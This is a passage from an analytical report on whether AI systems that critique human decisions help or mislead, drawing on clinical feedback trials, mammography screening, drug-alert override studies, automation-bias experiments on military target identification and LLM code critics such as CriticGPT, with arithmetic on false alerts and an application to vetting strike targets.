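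The health workers said the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of cases, and they changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. Slightly fewer revised plans left out a needed medicine (about 36%, down from 38%), but the number of tests the physicians considered useless went up. The feedback did not significantly improve the health workers' detection of malaria, urinary infection or anaemia, as judged by laboratory tests.

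Three academic doctors also reviewed the plans for 59 of the patients, using only the written records. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was about 16 percentage points lower for the revised ones. For the same 59 patients, the physicians who had met them found a drop of less than 4 points, which could be due to chance. Abaluck and colleagues can't tell who was right. Much of the disagreement was about high blood pressure. The academic doctors may have known more about its long-term risks, or the physicians may have known from talking to the patients that the extra treatment would achieve little.

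This disagreement matters for targeting because a lawyer or validation board reading a target folder is in the same position as the academic doctors. A critic could make the folder more thorough and consistent without making its description of the building any more accurate, and reviewers might still rate it more highly.

The health workers were also poor at filtering the advice. The model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest were unclear. Health workers adopted about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer, which is barely better than the 53% expected from choosing at random. One suggestion was to make sure that a malaria test was positive before treating the patient, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

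The study compared each plan before and after feedback, so differences between patients or health workers can't explain the result. However, nobody revised a plan without feedback, so some of the changes may have come from thinking again. If rethinking a plan tends to improve it, the study overstated the model's already small benefit. The setting was also artificial, because the health workers knew their plans would not affect the patients' treatment.

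### A second look at mammograms

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports PRAIM, a study that tested a much more selective critic. In Germany's breast-screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently, and if either sees something suspicious, a conference decides whether to recall her for more tests. The study followed 461,818 women at 12 sites between 2021 and 2023. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used software from the company Vara.

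One feature of the software, the safety net, is a comparative critic. It assesses every scan but shows nothing while the radiologist reads. If the radiologist calls a scan normal and the software rates it highly suspicious, an alert appears with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist accepts or rejects the alert. The safety net shows no alert when a radiologist calls a scan suspicious.

| Stage | Number of women |
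|---|---|
| At least one radiologist used the software | 260,739 |
| Software rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called it normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Recalled for more tests | 541 |
| Diagnosed with breast cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, and there was one cancer for every 11 alerts. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with about 15% of all women recalled in the AI group. Few critiquing systems have shown such a clear benefit with so few alerts.

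Eisemann and colleagues go too far when they write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. For many of the women, only one of the two radiologists was using the software, and the other might have spotted the cancer anyway. Also, 61 of the 204 were confined to the milk ducts, and some of those would never have become dangerous. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct, because finding out requires two to three years of follow-up. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, trials of AI in breast screening have not yet reported its effect on deaths from cancer.

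*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier project in Hungary that avoided some of the uncertainty about what the radiologists would have found alone. AI read the scans after the usual two readers and flagged some for a further human review, which found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women. The flagged scans went to a separate review, whereas PRAIM's radiologists decided whether to change their own readings.

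These critics may have done better than the one in Nigeria partly because they had better evidence. The screening software examined the mammogram itself, so it could find something the radiologist had overlooked. The models in Kenya and Nigeria were given only what a clinician had written. If the clinician never asked about a symptom, the model had no information about it to check. A critic that has only the old record of the storehouse is limited in much the same way. A critic that could examine recent images of the building would be closer to the screening software.

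Better evidence may not be enough, though. When Abaluck and colleagues gave their model the physicians' own descriptions of the patients, its advice improved only slightly. Judging a mammogram is also a narrower task than planning a patient's care, and critiquing systems may work better on narrow tasks.

### Sorting the normal scans beforehand

Vara's software has a second feature that works more like a recommender. Before anyone reads the scans, it tags those it rates clearly unsuspicious as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It tagged 59% of the scans in the AI group. Radiologists still had to read these scans, but with the tag already visible.

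Radiologists could choose for each scan whether to use Vara's software or their usual viewer. Some used Vara's software to read the scans it had tagged normal, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, which left the control group with more of the suspicious scans. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis to give the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be read in either viewer.

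On that analysis, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, while recalling about the same number of women. The 95% confidence interval for the relative increase runs from 6% to 31%. The researchers checked the result in several ways, but they did not assign scans at random, and statistical adjustment can't rule out every other difference between the groups. The result also combines the effects of both features, so it does not measure the safety net alone.

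The tags may have done some harm. Among women whose scans the software classified as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group (13 per 100,000) and 25 in 107,164 in the control group (23 per 100,000). Some radiologists may have looked less carefully at scans tagged normal and missed cancers they would otherwise have caught. But the difference is of borderline statistical significance, and radiologists switching between viewers could also explain it.

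PRAIM can't show whether critiquing or recommending works better, even though its software did both. The alerts were for the most suspicious scans and the tags were for the least suspicious, so radiologists never received both kinds of help with the same problem. The studies in Kenya, Nigeria and Hungary did not include a recommender.

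## What happens when the critic is wrong

AIDA's developers argued that working through a problem first gives people a basis for judging a critic. If they are right, a wrong objection should do little harm. To test this, researchers need to have people answer first and then give them advice that the researchers know is bad.

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared the two orders directly. Twenty students looked for rare tumours in mammograms, using software that drew a box around suspicious areas. In one condition, the students saw any boxes from the start. In the other, they searched the image and answered, then saw any boxes and answered again.

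On images that contained a tumour, students who answered first missed fewer tumours when the software had boxed the wrong part of the image, but more when it had boxed the right part. A wrong box on an image with no tumour is the closest of these cases to a critic's false alert, and there answering first made no measurable difference to the number of false alarms.

### Cadets, the public and an unreliable adviser

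Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024) reports a military version of the test. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

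Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure understates the adviser's influence, because random advice matches a person's first answer about half the time. If few people switched when the adviser agreed with them, they must have switched in nearly half of the rounds where it disagreed.

Participants who got every practice round right switched in 18% of rounds with AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. People with a moderate background in AI switched more than those with the least or the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do.

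In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice (summary tables) | 14% | 23% |
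| Changed their answer after advice (main text) | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, out of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, out of easy rounds where the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Kahn and colleagues give two different sets of overall switching rates and do not reconcile them, but in both the cadets switched a little over half as often as the public. They suggest that military education and training in AI explain why the cadets switched less, though they say they cannot prove it.

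The practice scores suggest a simpler reason. With only two possible answers, 52% is close to chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer. The cadets were still harder to mislead after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of ability.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. Kahn and colleagues treat the effect of testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible in general, but in this experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. An analyst might likewise accept an objection because the critic had tested well, without examining the objection itself.

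The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of easy rounds. This figure probably includes many rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer. The advice was right only about half the time, so if the figure counted only real rejections, people would have turned down roughly nine-tenths of the correct advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers cannot infer reliance on advice when the person and the AI already agree.

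The cadets were volunteers, 236 of the 529 invited, and earned a small amount of course credit. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and a wrong answer could not hurt anyone. The results show that people can resist some bad advice after giving their own answer first, but provide little evidence of how tired staff would behave during an operation.

### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more switching. In their first experiment, they reminded 135 people that errors could kill children, then briefly showed them eight images, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then showed one image again without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot, which had told participants it could make mistakes, agreed or disagreed at random.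 Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. In a second experiment, 423 people online reversed their identifications 67.3% of the time, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot's appearance made little difference, as people still reversed 65.1% of the time when the adviser was a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

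These participants could not look at the evidence again because the symbol had disappeared. They rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100, and the less confident they were, the more readily they changed them. But in the easy rounds of the cadet study, people could check the aircraft against a guide. The two studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but they suggest that answering first protects people from the critic's errors mainly when they can recheck the evidence.

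The participants did not know that the robot's answers were random, and they never learned which answers were right. Those who were unsure and believed the robot was competent therefore had some reason to defer to it. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not model how armed forces identify targets.

People may give a different account of their own behaviour. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, no participant described blindly following the robot, and several said they did not trust a computer's morals. When participants went along with the robot, they gave their own reasons, but people might also give their own reasons if the robot had persuaded them.

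### Whether a reason makes a wrong objection easier to reject

The aircraft and robot experiments both tested a second opinion given without a reason. A critic is supposed to give a reason, which the person may be able to check. If the critic objects that the health ministry lists a clinic at the site, the analyst can open the list and see whether the address matches. If the critic said only that the site is civilian, the analyst would have nothing to look up.

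A good test would let people answer a question, then give them the same wrong objection with no reason, a weak reason or a convincing one. The available evidence is less direct. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who were right at first mostly accepted a wrong answer if they thought a cited source supported it, and seldom accepted it otherwise. A visibly weak reason may therefore help people reject a wrong objection, while a reason that looks sound may make the objection more harmful.

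*AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested decisions about educational tutoring. Wrong AI suggestions misled people whether the suggestions came as a bare label, with written reasoning or with highlighted text. Tutors were generally harder to mislead than other participants, but the difference was not significant when the suggestion came with written reasoning alone.

People can also treat agreement between advisers as a reason to believe them. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions and could then revise their answers with help from AI. Wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first, but in more than 10% when two AIs gave the same wrong answer. Two critics that both relied on the old record of the storehouse could mislead an analyst in the same way.

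### Counting the answers gained and lost

When people answer before seeing the advice, researchers can count the answers they change afterward. The net gain is the number of wrong answers corrected minus the number of right answers abandoned.

Suppose analysts make 100 yes-or-no decisions about targets and get 80 right at first. A critic then correctly judges three-quarters of the right answers and three-quarters of the wrong ones. It therefore objects to 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 20 of the 80 right ones. More than half of its 35 objections are false alerts, because most of the answers were right to begin with.

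| How analysts respond | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| They give way to 60% of all objections | 9 | 12 | −3 |
| They give way to 60% of justified objections and 20% of false alerts | 9 | 4 | +5 |

The critic is the same in both rows. In the first, the analysts cannot tell justified objections from false alerts, and their accuracy drops to 77%. In the second, they can reject most of the false alerts, and their accuracy rises to 85%. This critic helps only if analysts accept false alerts less than three-quarters as often as they accept justified objections.

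In Holbrook's first experiment, the reported averages imply that for every 100 times the robot disagreed, participants corrected about 20 wrong answers and abandoned about 38 right ones, a net loss of about 18 right answers. The robot disagreed at random and participants were usually right, so most of its disagreements were wrong.

Better analysts have more right answers to abandon when the critic is wrong. If they got 95 of the 100 decisions right at first, the same critic would object to about four wrong answers and 24 right ones. Even with the more careful responses in the second row, they would correct about two wrong answers and abandon about five right ones. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, found a similar pattern in mammography, where a computer aid helped weaker readers and hindered stronger ones.

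With targets, the two kinds of change are not equally important. If a critic objects only to nominations, a false alert can remove a sound target from the list, while a justified objection may save a clinic. A commander might reasonably accept losing 12 sound targets to remove nine protected sites. That argument does not apply when a comparative critic objects to leaving a site out, because the objection could put the clinic back on the list.

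### When people take silence as approval

A critic can also be wrong by raising no objection. People may then take its silence as approval and make an error of omission.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied early software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. They chose 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, and included nine cancers on which the software had placed no mark. Twenty film readers saw the cases with the software's output, and 19 others saw them without it.

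Readers with the software made the right decision 21% of the time for the nine cancers it did not mark, compared with 46% for readers without it. After the researchers removed cases that were probably impossible to detect, the figures were 33% and 54%. The instructions told readers to examine the films before looking at the software's marks, so they had a chance to form their own view.

The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random. The unaided readers also did better on cancers that the software had marked correctly (90% against 81%), so they may have been better readers in general. But that gap is much smaller than the one for unmarked cancers.

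Software that correctly left a healthy case unmarked helped readers, who were correct on 94% of these cases with the software and 88% without it. The software typically placed about two marks per case, so a case with none stood out.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers stopped searching too soon. Others may have noticed something suspicious but decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. An analyst uneasy about the age of the storehouse record could dismiss the doubt in the same way if the critic raised no objection.

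Knowing that a check will follow can also make the first decision worse. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people searched less of an image when they expected software to check it afterwards. Deciding first helps only if people do the work properly, and expecting a critique may make that less likely.

Spelling checkers can have a similar effect. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported a study in which 33 undergraduates proofread a one-page letter. Those with higher verbal test scores made an average of five errors unaided but 16 with the software. For those with lower scores, the averages were 12.3 and 17. The groups were small, and the totals combine two kinds of error: mistakes that students missed because the software had not marked them, and correct phrases that they changed because it had.

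A critic's silence is reassuring only to the extent that the critic could have detected an error. In the example with 100 decisions, the critic raises no objection to 65 answers, of which five are wrong. An answer that passes is therefore wrong about 8% of the time, compared with 20% before the check. But that figure is an average, and if the critic had only the old records, its silence would be no evidence about whether a storehouse had become a clinic.

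Language models may be especially poor at detecting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which models caught inserted errors six to seven times more often than omissions. A model might therefore catch a false statement in a target folder but miss that no one has recently confirmed how the building is used.

Designers can tell users what a critic's silence means. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* that people interpret an adviser's silence according to the rule they were given for when it offers advice. For example, a critic could report that it found no conflict with the no-strike list but had no recent information about the building's use. A general warning that the software can fail may not be enough. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection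 aids cancer detection*, a mild warning had no effect on over-reliance, but a stronger one reduced it.

Another safeguard is to keep reviewing cases that the critic passes. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for a US food-assistance programme. When staff reviewed only the cases that the AI flagged, 21 jurisdictions met their goal for payment errors if the AI flagged every error it could detect, and 17 did if it flagged only 60% of those errors. When staff also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, the figures were 27 and 25. People could similarly vet some of the target nominations to which the critic raised no objection, using sources that the critic did not have.

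## Why people override alerts

Although people in laboratory studies often followed an adviser that was wrong, hospital doctors dismiss most warnings from the software that checks their drug orders, including some that are right.

When a doctor enters an order, the software checks it against the patient's record and a database of rules. It may show an alert if the drug interacts with another the patient takes, if the record lists an allergy to it, or if the dose is too high for someone with weak kidneys. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert by going ahead anyway. The software is an analytical critic because it tests the doctor's order without choosing a drug itself. Hospitals have used such systems for decades, and their logs are the largest record of how people respond to a critic in daily work.

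### How often doctors override

In 2006 van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the early studies and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts, according to *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information*. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reported a similar range, 46.2% to 96.2%, across 23 studies.

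Two later reviews calculated average override rates for drug interaction alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) reported 90%. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reported 79.8%, with rates in single studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Hospitals differ so much that neither average is a good guide to the rate at any one of them.

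Clinical systems can produce a very large number of alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports 4.4 million alerts for 5.1 million prescribed medications at two Saudi hospitals. Inpatient orders set off 323 alerts per 100 medications, and doctors overrode 95% of all alerts. High override rates are common but not inevitable. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, also from Saudi Arabia, found that doctors accepted 71% to 78% of alerts, depending on the type of visit.

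The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to alerts after seeing many irrelevant ones. An override rate does not measure fatigue, because a doctor with perfect attention would also override every irrelevant alert. O'Sullivan and colleagues found no consistent measure of fatigue in the 44 studies they reviewed.

A change in the override rate over time is better evidence of alert fatigue than a single rate. At two large American medical centres, overrides of allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*. Fatigue would produce such a rise, but so would a growing share of irrelevant alerts. *Reducing Prescription Errors Through Information Intervention* (Shao, Choudhary and Majumdar, 2026) cites a finding by Ancker and colleagues that the override rate rises by 1% with every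 additional 100 alerts.

### Which overrides were justified

To find out whether doctors were right to override, researchers have pharmacists or physicians compare a sample of overrides with the patients' charts and published guidelines. Poly and colleagues give these ranges:

| Type of alert | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Allergy | 63.4–100% |
| Dose | 43.9–88.8% |
| Drug interaction | 0–95% |
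| Kidney function | 27–87.5% |
| Older patients | 14.3–57% |

The true range for kidney alerts is wider, since one study in their table found only 12%. In one intensive-care study reviewers approved none of the overrides of drug-interaction alerts, and in another they approved 82%. The spread probably reflects differences in the rules, the patients and the standard for an acceptable reason. Careless judging does not explain it, because reviewers within a study usually agreed.

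*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices that had screened out many unimportant ones. Doctors still overrode 60% of 24,849 alerts. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 doctors who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% of these 496 appropriate. The other overrides exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart. Doctors who overrode less often may have chosen better, so the result does not show that nearly a third of all overrides were unsafe.

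An override can also be justified when the alert is correct. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92.2% of interaction alerts. The most common reason was "will monitor as recommended" (33%), followed by a promise to adjust the dose (27.1%). A doctor who keeps a risky pair of drugs but orders extra blood tests has made good use of the alert, but the override is logged in the same way as one by a doctor who picks "will monitor" just to clear the screen.

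A second person can also find harmful overrides by reviewing them straight away. At the teaching hospital in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts that the system rated very severe. Pharmacists then reviewed overrides and recommended a change in 3.2% of them, and doctors accepted 79.2% of those recommendations. One combination of two blood thinners accounted for half of all alerts.

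All five studies in Poly and colleagues' review that measured harm found more of it after inappropriate overrides. The evidence that alerts as a whole protect patients is weaker. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*. Alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed, but the odds of a harmful interaction were only 14% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 44% lower to 34% higher.

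### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 2% of 1,000 orders are faulty, and a critic catches 90% of the faulty orders and passes 90% of the sound ones. It raises 18 true alerts on the 20 faulty orders and 98 false alerts on the 980 sound ones. Only 18 of its 116 alerts, or 15.5%, are correct.

In general, let f be the share of orders that are faulty, s the share of faults the critic catches and p the share of sound orders it passes. The share of alerts that are right is then

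fs / [fs + (1 − f)(1 − p)]

When f is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless p is very close to 1. The table shows the effects of rarer faults and of a more selective critic.

| Faulty orders per 1,000 | Faults caught | Sound orders passed | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 90% | 18 | 98 | 15.5% |
| 2 | 90% | 90% | 1.8 | 99.8 | 1.8% |
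| 20 | 90% | 99% | 18 | 9.8 | 64.7% |
| 20 | 60% | 99% | 12 | 9.8 | 55.0% |
| 2 | 60% | 99% | 1.2 | 10 | 10.7% |

A doctor who judged every alert correctly would override 98 of the 116 alerts from the critic in the first row, or 84.5%. That rate falls between the two averages that the reviews found in real hospitals. The table's figures are invented, so the match may be a coincidence, but the example shows that a very high override rate can occur without any carelessness.

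It also suggests how people could become careless. A doctor who dismissed all 116 alerts without reading them would be right 84.5% of the time and might never learn what happened to the other 18 patients.

In the second row, the critic is as good as before, but more than 98% of its alerts are wrong because the fault is rarer. Checks for the gravest faults may have the same problem, since those faults are often the rarest.

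Making the critic more selective helps a great deal, but it usually misses more faults as a result. The critic in the fourth row misses eight of the 20 faulty orders, while the one in the first row misses two. The fourth-row critic could still prevent more errors. If doctors acted on 80% of its 12 true alerts, they would correct about ten orders. If the first-row critic's many false alerts led doctors to act on only 30% of its 18 true alerts, they would correct about five.

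Target nomination could have the same problem. Suppose analysts nominate 100 old storehouses whose records nobody has confirmed in the past 30 days, and one is now a clinic. A rule about the age of evidence would correctly flag all 100 records as old. A fresh check would confirm the record for the other 99, and an analyst might have stopped checking by the time the clinic came up.

### What hospitals have tried

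Doctors in intensive care override about 90% of drug-interaction alerts, and most of these overrides seem appropriate, according to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*. The best evidence for a remedy comes from a trial in which Bakker and colleagues turned off the alerts that did not matter for intensive care, starting at different times in different units. Among 9,887 patients, the number of high-risk drug combinations that staff gave fell by about 12%. Staff also monitored more of the remaining combinations properly. Removing alerts therefore made prescribing safer, although the trial's main measure was risky combinations, not injuries.

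Cutting alerts does not necessarily lower override rates. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they stayed high even after hospitals had removed many alerts, which follows from the arithmetic if the remaining faults are rare.

Labeling alerts by severity seems to do little on its own to focus doctors' attention on the worst ones. Doctors at the teaching hospital overrode most alerts in the "very severe" category. At another hospital in Poly and colleagues' review, doctors overrode 96% of alerts about major interactions and 95.6% of all interaction alerts. Neither study compared ranked alerts with unranked ones. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, concludes only that severity tiers and requiring reasons for overrides have proved feasible at single sites.

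Requiring doctors to give a reason for overriding an alert is meant to make them think first, but Shao and colleagues note that many leave the box blank or type something arbitrary to get past it. At the two Saudi hospitals, 37.7% of overrides had no reason logged. A target analyst who had to justify an override could likewise type a stock phrase such as "will confirm before strike".

Shao and colleagues tested an alert that let doctors carry on without responding. For a month in 2022, HealthPlix, an Indian company that supplies medical records software and employs one of the researchers, gave it to 473 doctors chosen at random from 1,701. When a doctor prescribed two drugs with a major interaction, the first turned light red and a warning sign appeared beside the second.

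Doctors with the highlights prescribed 8.6% fewer of these combinations than they would have without them. They had averaged 2.16 a day, so this is about one fewer every five working days. The result is solid, since it is based on 2.81 million prescriptions and the effect lasted all month. But doctors still prescribed more than nine-tenths of the combinations. The experiment compared the highlights with no alerts, so it does not show whether highlights work better than pop-ups. Some of the combinations may also have been justified, since the experiment identified errors using the company's database rather than a reviewer's judgment.

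### Using more information about the patient

Many false alerts arise because a rule ignores something in the patient's record. The teaching hospital's system searched too long a period for interacting drugs and did not use the heart-rhythm measurements that would show whether a patient was at risk. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes a similar approach for allergies, which checks for notes that the patient has taken the drug before without trouble.

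According to the same study, false alerts can turn overriding into a habit, so removing them may also help doctors notice the true ones.

*Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems* reports that a children's hospital in Tennessee cut the number of interaction alerts that interrupted clinicians by 40%, by suppressing some and using patients' records to filter others. The 40% is a reduction in alerts rather than errors, so it does not show whether any of the removed alerts mattered.

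Pharmacists can also filter alerts. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* cites a study in which pharmacists raised the share of correct alerts from 20.1% to 71% before doctors saw them. The paper's own hybrid system also sends its alerts to pharmacists, and between 13.6% and 57.1% of those alerts were correct. This protects doctors' attention, but pharmacists still have to review the many false alerts.

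Machine learning could take over some of that work. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies. The number of alerts fell by 14% to 90% in the studies that measured it, but the share of alerts that were right ranged from 9% to 100%. Only two hospitals had put their systems into use, and nobody had validated a system on outside data.

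One of those two hospitals, in Israel, used a commercial program called Medaware, which looks for unusual prescriptions. Its percentages look far better than those of the hospital's existing rules. Converting them to counts per 1,000 prescriptions gives a different impression:

| Per 1,000 prescriptions | Existing rules | Medaware |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 371 | 4 |
| Clinically relevant alerts | 59 (16%) | 3.4 (85%) |
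| Alerts that changed practice | 20 (5.3%) | 1.7 (43%) |

If these percentages hold for all the alerts, the noisy old rules changed practice more than ten times as often as Medaware did. They were not necessarily better, because they also produced over 300 irrelevant alerts, and Medaware may have caught more serious problems. Most of Medaware's alerts came after the doctor had prescribed, when the patient's condition changed, and the old rules did not monitor such changes. Still, a critic can have a high share of correct alerts and catch few problems.

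Other filters learn from doctors' past responses. Liu and colleagues trained several to hide alerts that doctors would probably not act on. The best hid 54% of alerts while keeping at least 99% of those that doctors had acted on. But such a filter treats every override as evidence that the alert was useless, so if doctors regularly made the same harmful override, it would learn to hide the alert that could have stopped them.

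### Faults that language models invent

A language model can consider a patient's whole record, as a pharmacist does, but it can also flag a problem that does not exist. *Safety Monitoring of High-Risk Antibiotics Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that language models have fabricated drug interactions and references.

In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) tested a language model on the records of 277 patients in north-west England. An experienced clinician graded its output. The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem and correctly raised no problem for 83.1% of the 71 who did not. But it got everything right, including the remedy, for only 46.9% of patients.

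The system sometimes fabricated facts. In three cases it misdescribed the heart drug Monomil XL, once as containing a blood thinner, once as a different type of heart drug and once as an opioid. But only 14% of its failures were factual errors, and more often it misread the situation. For example, when a patient had prescriptions for two strengths of the same tablet, it recommended stopping one as a duplicate, although the doctor had combined them to reach a dose that no single tablet provides.

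The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and it had no drug reference to consult. Newer models with a reference would probably invent less, but they might still misread a record that left out the doctor's intentions, as these coded records did.

The model was also inconsistent. When the researchers reran it on patients it had passed, it flagged 37% of them. The clinician saw the model's output before judging each case, which probably made the clinician more likely to agree with it.

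The share of such a critic's alerts that are right depends heavily on how common faults are. Among patients whom standard safety rules had not flagged, Normand and colleagues estimated that 41.5% had a problem and that 90.2% of the model's flags were right. Those patients had years of prescriptions in which a problem could be found. If a critic also caught every fault and passed 92.3% of sound cases, but checked single orders of which 2% were faulty, only about 21% of its alerts would be right.

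### Catching more faults means inventing more

Software developers have measured the trade-off between catching errors and raising false alarms most directly. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find errors in code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs and to rate critiques of the altered code without knowing who or what had written them. CriticGPT caught more of the bugs than human reviewers did, but it also reported more bugs that didn't exist.

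Critic models that made more claims caught more real bugs and also raised more false or trivial ones. The researchers could adjust this balance by changing the length of the critiques, but they did not know which balance was best. People who edited CriticGPT's drafts caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and invented fewer, though they still invented more than people working without it.

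The researchers also tried CriticGPT on answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it objected, a second reviewer agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. These answers presumably contained few real faults, so the base-rate calculation would predict a low share of useful objections.

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a successor that OpenAI had in daily use by late 2025. They deliberately let it miss some bugs so that more of its comments would be right, because programmers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. Changing its instructions could make it report anything from only the most certain and critical bugs to everything it found. When it had access to the whole codebase and could run the code, it caught more critical bugs and raised fewer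 false alarms. Penda Health also made its red warnings harder to trigger, but better evidence can reduce false alerts without making a system miss more real problems.

OpenAI's programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments, far more often than people act on most drug alerts. This does not prove the comments were right, since people also accept wrong objections.

Trębacz and colleagues propose showing a comment only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost. Let q be the probability that the comment is right, S the cost it saves if so, V the cost of checking it and F the further damage from a false alarm. The comment is worth showing when

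qS − V − (1 − q)F > 0, or q > (V + F) / (S + F)

With V = 1, F = 2 and S = 20, the comment needs about a 14% chance of being right. The critic in the first row of the base-rate table, at 15.5%, would barely meet that threshold. If S is 2,000, as it might be when the fault is a clinic on a target list, a 0.15% chance is enough.

This seems to justify showing analysts almost every possible objection about a protected site only because the formula considers one alert at a time and assumes that somebody checks it. If each false alert makes the analyst less likely to read the next, F has to include the expected harm from overlooking a true one later. That harm is also very large when the site is a clinic, so the threshold rises again.

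## What each design does to skill

A critic needs a user who can produce a reasonable first answer. Deskilling, the loss of a person's unaided ability after working with an aid, could therefore make a critic less useful over time, even if the software stayed the same.

A recommender produces the answer, so people get less practice at producing answers themselves. A critic leaves that work to the person but takes over some of the checking, so an analyst who knows that the software flags every record older than 30 days may stop checking the dates.

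Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews experiments on AI and learning and explains why lost practice could matter. Psychologists distinguish performance (how well people do a task at the time) from learning (the change that lasts). The effort of recalling facts, monitoring one's own work and correcting mistakes often makes learning last longer. An aid that removes that effort can improve performance while reducing learning. Both designs carry this risk, since people get practice from both producing an answer and checking it.

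### Colonoscopy before and after AI

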